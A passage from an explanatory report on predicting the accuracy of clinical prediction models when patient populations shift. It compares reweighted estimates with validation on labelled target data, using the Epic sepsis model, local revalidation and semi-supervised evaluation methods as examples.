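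The evidence from real data is also weaker than it looks. Reddy and colleagues measured how much P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) differ between populations in eight of the tasks, and found that all four had changed. For seven tasks, they report a shift in P(Y|X) of about two bits, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome can't carry more than one bit. The shift in P(Y|X) must also equal the shift in P(Y) plus the shift in P(X|Y), minus the shift in P(X). For hospital readmission, the other three figures imply 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078 bits, not the 2.03 in the paper. Across the eight tasks, the implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42 bits. If the other estimates are sound, P(Y|X) still changes in every task, but by far less than the paper reports.

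Finding all four changes would not prove that a hidden confounder caused them. If a state's population ages and the state also changes its food stamp rules, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change without any confounder. Reddy and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest possible confounders, but this does not show that any of those confounders had an effect.

Their comparison of input sets gives only partial support. The table shows average source and target accuracy across the eight tasks, without tuning. Group DRO trains the model to do well on the worst-performing group, and REx penalises differences in loss between populations.

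| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% → 61.2% | 68.2% → 63.0% | 71.2% → 64.9% |
| REx | 54.4% → 56.6% | 62.3% → 63.5% | 59.7% → 63.1% |

The strict causal inputs did worst in the target with every method. But for three of the five methods, the arguably causal inputs did slightly better than all inputs. Most of the gain over the strict set therefore came from adding inputs that may well be causes, and the strict set's omission of a cause explains that gain without any confounding. The English-proficiency result from Puerto Rico also fits this simpler explanation, since speaking English probably affects what people earn.

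### Choosing inputs and predicting accuracy

Nastl and Hardt offer another reason why using all inputs might work best. If each population is a reweighted version of the others, the best possible classifier is the same in all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift with overlap. Their argument is compatible with the finding that conditional shift is common, although the two seem to conflict.

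Advice about which inputs to train on can be good even when the estimate of accuracy is badly wrong. In the hospital example, suppose that 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have the disease, and that the model predicts "healthy" for everyone. It is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If the risk among older patients rises to 40%, accuracy in that group falls to 60%, but "healthy" is still the best prediction for each of them. The hospital has chosen the best classifier in both periods, yet the evaluator's estimate of accuracy for year 4 is still six points too high.

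The simplest estimate is that accuracy will not change, so its error is the fall in accuracy itself. By this measure, causal inputs did not make performance easier to predict in the 16 tasks. Whether they improve reweighted estimates is unknown, because even a large fall may be entirely predictable, like the hospital's fall from 86% to 78% when only the age mix changes. Testing this would require reweighting each model's source errors and comparing the result with its actual target accuracy, which Nastl and Hardt did not do.

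Such a comparison would also need better models than some of those in the study. In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The accuracy of a model that always does this equals the share of people with that outcome, so a fall in its accuracy reflects the difference in P(Y) between the populations and does not show whether P(Y | causal inputs) is stable.

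An evaluator can improve the weights by including inputs that the model doesn't use. The choice of inputs has to start from how the source and target differ. For example, English proficiency would be worth including when a model moves from California to Puerto Rico, but apparently not when it moves from California to South Dakota.

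## How the predictions compare with testing on labelled target data

Direct validation does not require the stability assumption. If the hospital picks year-4 patients at random and finds out which of them have the disease, the share of correct predictions is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, whatever has changed since the original test. But labels cost money, so the sample may be small and the estimate imprecise. A reweighted estimate uses all the old labels and usually has less random error, but it is biased if the stability assumption is false. It tends to be closer to the true accuracy than direct validation when that bias is small and the hospital can afford only a few new labels.

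### How many labels a reweighted estimate is worth

Mean squared error puts the two methods on one scale, because it is the variance plus the square of the bias. With m random target labels, direct validation has a variance of A(1 − A)/m, where A is the true accuracy in the target, and no bias. Write V for the variance of the reweighted estimate and B for its bias. The two methods are equally good when

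m = A(1 − A) / (V + B²).

In the hospital example, 60% of year-4 patients are older, and the source test included 800 younger and 200 older patients. The variance of the reweighted estimate is therefore

V = 0.4² × (0.9 × 0.1)/800 + 0.6² × (0.7 × 0.3)/200 = 0.000396,

which is the square of the 2.0-point standard error found earlier. If accuracy within each group holds, B is zero and A is 78%, so m = 0.1716/0.000396 = 433. The 1,000 old labels are then as useful as about 433 random labels from year 4.

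If accuracy among older patients has fallen by ten points, A is 72% and B is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Then m = 0.2016/(0.000396 + 0.0036) = 50.5, so 51 new labels give a slightly more accurate estimate than the 1,000 old ones. Collecting more source data would hardly help in this case. With 10,000 old labels, the reweighted estimate would be only about as accurate as an estimate from 55 new labels, compared with 4,333 if the assumption held.

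To try other figures, let s be the share of older patients in the target data and d the fall in accuracy among them. Then B = s × d, and the true accuracy is A = (1 − s) × 90% + s × (70% − d). In the formula for V, s replaces 0.6 and 1 − s replaces 0.4. The table gives m to the nearest ten.

| Older share in the target | No fall | Falls by 2 points | Falls by 5 points | Falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
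| 30% | 900 | 750 | 390 | 150 |
| 60% | 430 | 330 | 140 | 50 |
| 80% | 280 | 210 | 90 | 30 |

The evaluator doesn't know d, but backtests give an idea of the total error. If the hospital's past predictions were typically off by 3.8 points, as in the earlier example, a prediction is about as accurate as an estimate from 120 labelled patients. The hospital should then prefer the prediction if it can label only 50 patients, but direct validation if it can label 500.

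Matching direct validation with 51 labels is a low standard, though, because its standard error is 6.3 points. Its 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, so the hospital could not use it to tell whether accuracy was 72% or 78%.

These numbers also apply only to accuracy. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, a random sample of 433 will contain about nine of them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At 2% prevalence, that requires labelling at least 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

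### The Epic sepsis model

Testing on labelled data can also reveal errors that no reweighting would detect. In the best-known example, from 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, on nearly 40,000 of their own hospital's admissions from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis.

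Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Reweighting Epic's test data to resemble Michigan's patients would not have revealed the problem, because the errors would still have been measured against Epic's labels.

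*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

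In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each fine-tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the outside test broadly confirmed the company's figures.

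Even so, a hospital could not have copied another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

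If the hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was, and sepsis caused the model's inputs, the AUC of a fixed model should have been the same everywhere. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model detects sepsis more easily when it begins before admission than when it begins in hospital, in which case the patients with sepsis also differed between sites. Fine-tuning may explain some of the variation too, since it gave each site a slightly different model.

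Lower scores in outside tests are common for other models too. A review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, found that no tool had an average AUC above 0.79, according to TechTarget. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) found that the AUC of models that predict kidney injury in intensive care often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside data, and that only a third of the studies had run such a test.

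A more careful test on data from the same hospitals can expose a weakness. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-out images. The AUC fell to 0.67 when its developers compared patients with and without fractures who were otherwise similar. When they also matched scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance, because the model had largely learned which patients get which kind of scan.

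### What a labelled sample leaves out

A labelled sample describes one place and period, and may be a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, a model that predicts death from Covid-19 in hospital had an average AUC of 0.77, but the 95% range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that relied on a good result from another country could therefore find that the model predicts about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

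Labels can also arrive too late, as they do for five-year cancer survival. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A sudden fall in performance on the earlier outcome is a useful warning, but using it to estimate 30-day performance requires assuming that the relation between early and late deaths is stable.

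Some cases never get a label. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so cases that nobody recognised or treated counted as healthy. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 measured there does not cover them.

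Small samples can miss rare failures. If a software fault affects one patient in 200, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of including no affected patients. Even finding no failures in 300 patients is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of 1%.

Testing on labelled data cannot cover patients who have not arrived yet. Suppose the hospital must decide today whether to buy the model for four years. It could label 5,000 current patients and confirm that accuracy is 86% to within one percentage point, but accuracy in year 4 would still depend on how far the population ages and whether treatment changes. The hospital therefore needs a projection or a worst-case bound, either of which relies on the stability assumption.

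### Recurring local validation

One response to these limits is to test repeatedly at each site where a model is used. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue against treating a test on one or a few outside datasets as proof that a model is safe. Researchers often choose such datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will be used on. Many models also rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. The paper questions how a model for readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

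Under this proposal, each hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compares them with what happens. It fine-tunes the model on these records, puts it into use, and repeats the test at intervals. The hospital needs further records to test the fine-tuned version, because the silent-mode score is for the model before fine-tuning.

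Other researchers mostly accept the case for local testing but not for dropping external validation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, and says it should be repeated as care changes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) says local tests may be enough to check performance at a single hospital, but a model meant for many hospitals needs testing across them. *Targeted validation* requires only that the test data represent the intended patients and setting, so an outside dataset may be unnecessary if the original data were large and already represented them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) agrees, and warns that journals that insist on external validation encourage researchers to use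 small or unrepresentative datasets.

The disagreement arises partly because people want to know different things. A hospital wants to know how well the model works on its own patients, and the best way to find out is to test it locally. Regulators and developers want to know how much performance varies between hospitals, which a test at one hospital can't show.

Frequent testing can also be too imprecise to detect a small fall in performance. If the hospital with ageing patients labels 100 patients every quarter, the difference between two quarterly results has a standard error of about six points, which is as large as the fall it is trying to detect. It would have to pool results from several quarters, which would delay the warning.

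A more serious problem arises once clinicians act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real ability stayed constant while its alerts led to effective treatment for a growing share of patients. When that share had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these results might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

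They correct for this by estimating how many outcomes the model's use has prevented. In the earlier heart attack example, a drug prevents half of the 100 heart attacks expected among the 200 flagged patients, and the patients who were not flagged have 40. In the local test, only 50 of the 200 alerts therefore count as correct, or 25%. If the drug lowered the risk of such patients by 25 percentage points in a trial, the hospital can infer that treatment prevented 200 × 25% = 50 heart attacks. Adding them back gives 100 correct alerts out of 200, or 50%. Sensitivity rises from 50/90 = 56% to 100/140 = 71%, its value before anyone used the model.

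So a test on labelled data may also need a causal assumption, here that the drug works as well in these patients as the hospital believes. Ansari and colleagues' method also assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. Withholding the predictions for a random group of patients would avoid most of these assumptions, but this is hard to justify once clinicians rely on the model.

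The opposite error, in which a harmful model passes the test, is more dangerous. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves a form of artificial lung support for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the treatment, and they die. The model would then look accurate in each new test at the hospital, and retraining would lower the predicted chance to zero. To find out whether using a model helps patients, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use it or not.

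### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled records

An evaluator with some target labels can use the unlabelled records too. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a guess for every record and uses the labels to correct the guesses. For accuracy, let g(x) be the guessed probability that the model is right for a patient with inputs x, and let r be 1 if it was right and 0 if not. With N unlabelled and m randomly chosen labelled records from the target, the estimate is

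Â = (1/N) Σ g(x) over unlabelled records + (1/m) Σ (r − g(x)) over labelled records.

The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator, but its correction comes from target labels, so it needs no stability assumption. Suppose the hospital guesses that the model is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, as in the source. These guesses average 78% over 1,000 unlabelled year-4 records. Among 100 labelled patients, 40 younger and 60 older, the hospital would therefore expect 78 correct predictions, but the model was right for only 72. The correction is −6 points, which lowers the estimate to 72%.

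Bad guesses make the result less precise but don't bias it. Good guesses reduce the random error, though only slightly in this example, because age is a weak predictor of whether the model will be right for a particular patient. The standard error falls from 4.5 to 4.3 points, as if the hospital had labelled 110 patients instead of 100. If the guesses explained half of the variation in r, 100 labels would give about the same precision as 200 labels without guesses.

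Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, get more out of the unlabelled records by evaluating several models at once. Their method, SSME, treats the models' scores as a mixture with one component for each true class. It works in four steps:

1. Give each unlabelled record a provisional label, based on the models' average score.
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed within each class, using the real labels where they exist.
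3. Recalculate the probability of each class for every unlabelled record, and repeat the second step with these probabilities until the results settle.
4. Draw labels at random from the final probabilities, calculate the performance measure, and average it over many draws.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled records, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks, including predicting hospital admission and detecting toxic online comments. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Compared with using the labels alone, SSME reduced the error of the accuracy estimates 5.6-fold with 20 labels, 3-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100, so it helps most when labels are scarce. AUC was harder to estimate, with an average error of 3.6 points for SSME and 4.3 for the next best method.

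In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled records came from the same distribution, so the hospital would have to label year-4 patients. If it combined old labels with new unlabelled records, it would again be assuming stability, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave that case to future work. SSME also learns from agreement between models, so a mistake that all the models share could look like a correct answer, and 20 labels may be too few to reveal it.

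### Choosing which patients to label

Labelling patients at random is simple but not always efficient. Active testing, one of the methods that Shanmugam and colleagues compared with theirs, uses a model's predictions to choose which records to label. The evaluator then has to correct for that choice. If the hospital labels 80 older and 20 younger patients, the model will be right for about 66% of them, and the evaluator must weight the groups back to 60% and 40% to get the true accuracy of 72%.

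The hospital can reduce the number of labels further if it knows which patients the change affects. Suppose a new treatment affects only older patients, and everyone agrees that nothing has changed for younger ones. The hospital can then keep the old figure of 90% for younger patients and spend all 100 labels on older ones. If the model is right for 60 of them, estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Random labelling would need about 230 labels to reach the same standard error. Any change among younger patients would then go unnoticed if only older patients were labelled, so a cautious hospital would label some younger ones as well.

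*Adapting, Fast and Slow*, a paper from December 2025, applies the same idea to training a model. If the target shares a mechanism with the source, the error in learning it shrinks with the number of source records, which is usually large, but if the mechanism has changed, the error shrinks only with the number of target labels. When a prediction depends on several mechanisms, these errors add up, so the number of labels needed depends on how many mechanisms have changed.

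Prediction in the target can work even when no conditional distribution is stable. In one example, the outcome is X₁ minus X₂ plus noise in the source, and X₃ minus X₂ plus the same kind of noise in the target. P(Y|X) differs between the two, but both use the same subtraction. Someone who knows this can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to the new inputs without any target labels. Otherwise, they can train a predictor for every possible arrangement of the inputs, fewer than a hundred with three inputs, and use a few target labels to pick the best.

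In simulations where the source contained all the necessary mechanisms, this search needed about 5 labels to match a method given the true structure if the data included the intermediate steps, and about 15 if they did not. When the source lacked the final mechanism, the search did no better than training on target labels alone. These simulations tested learning a predictor in small artificial systems with no hidden confounders, so 5 or 15 labels would not be enough to measure the accuracy of a hospital's model.

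Target labels can also test the stability assumption, but as with tests on past data, a test on a small sample can easily miss a ten-point fall. If an evaluator kept the estimate of 78% because the test found no significant change, that estimate could be six points too high. Whether or not the test finds a change, it is better to use the labels to correct the estimate, as prediction-powered inference does, and to report the size of the correction with its confidence interval.

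### A decision table

The right combination depends on which target data exist and whether the evaluator is asking about the present or a later year. For any future year, the first row of the table applies, even if the evaluator has labels from this year.

| Data from the target | What to report | What has to be true | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | A projection for the expected changes, and the worst case over a stated range | The range includes the change that occurs | Backtest on old records, and ask which treatments, definitions or customers are about to change |
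| Inputs but no outcomes | A reweighted estimate, with an interval widened to match past backtest errors | The chosen conditional distribution is stable, and the source contains every kind of target case | Label a small sample, including the groups that have grown most and those whose treatment has changed |
| Inputs and some outcomes | A direct estimate, made more precise with the unlabelled records | The evaluator chose the labelled cases at random or with known probabilities, and the model's use has not altered the outcomes, or the evaluator has corrected for this | Compare the result with the reweighted estimate, and repeat the test after any major change |
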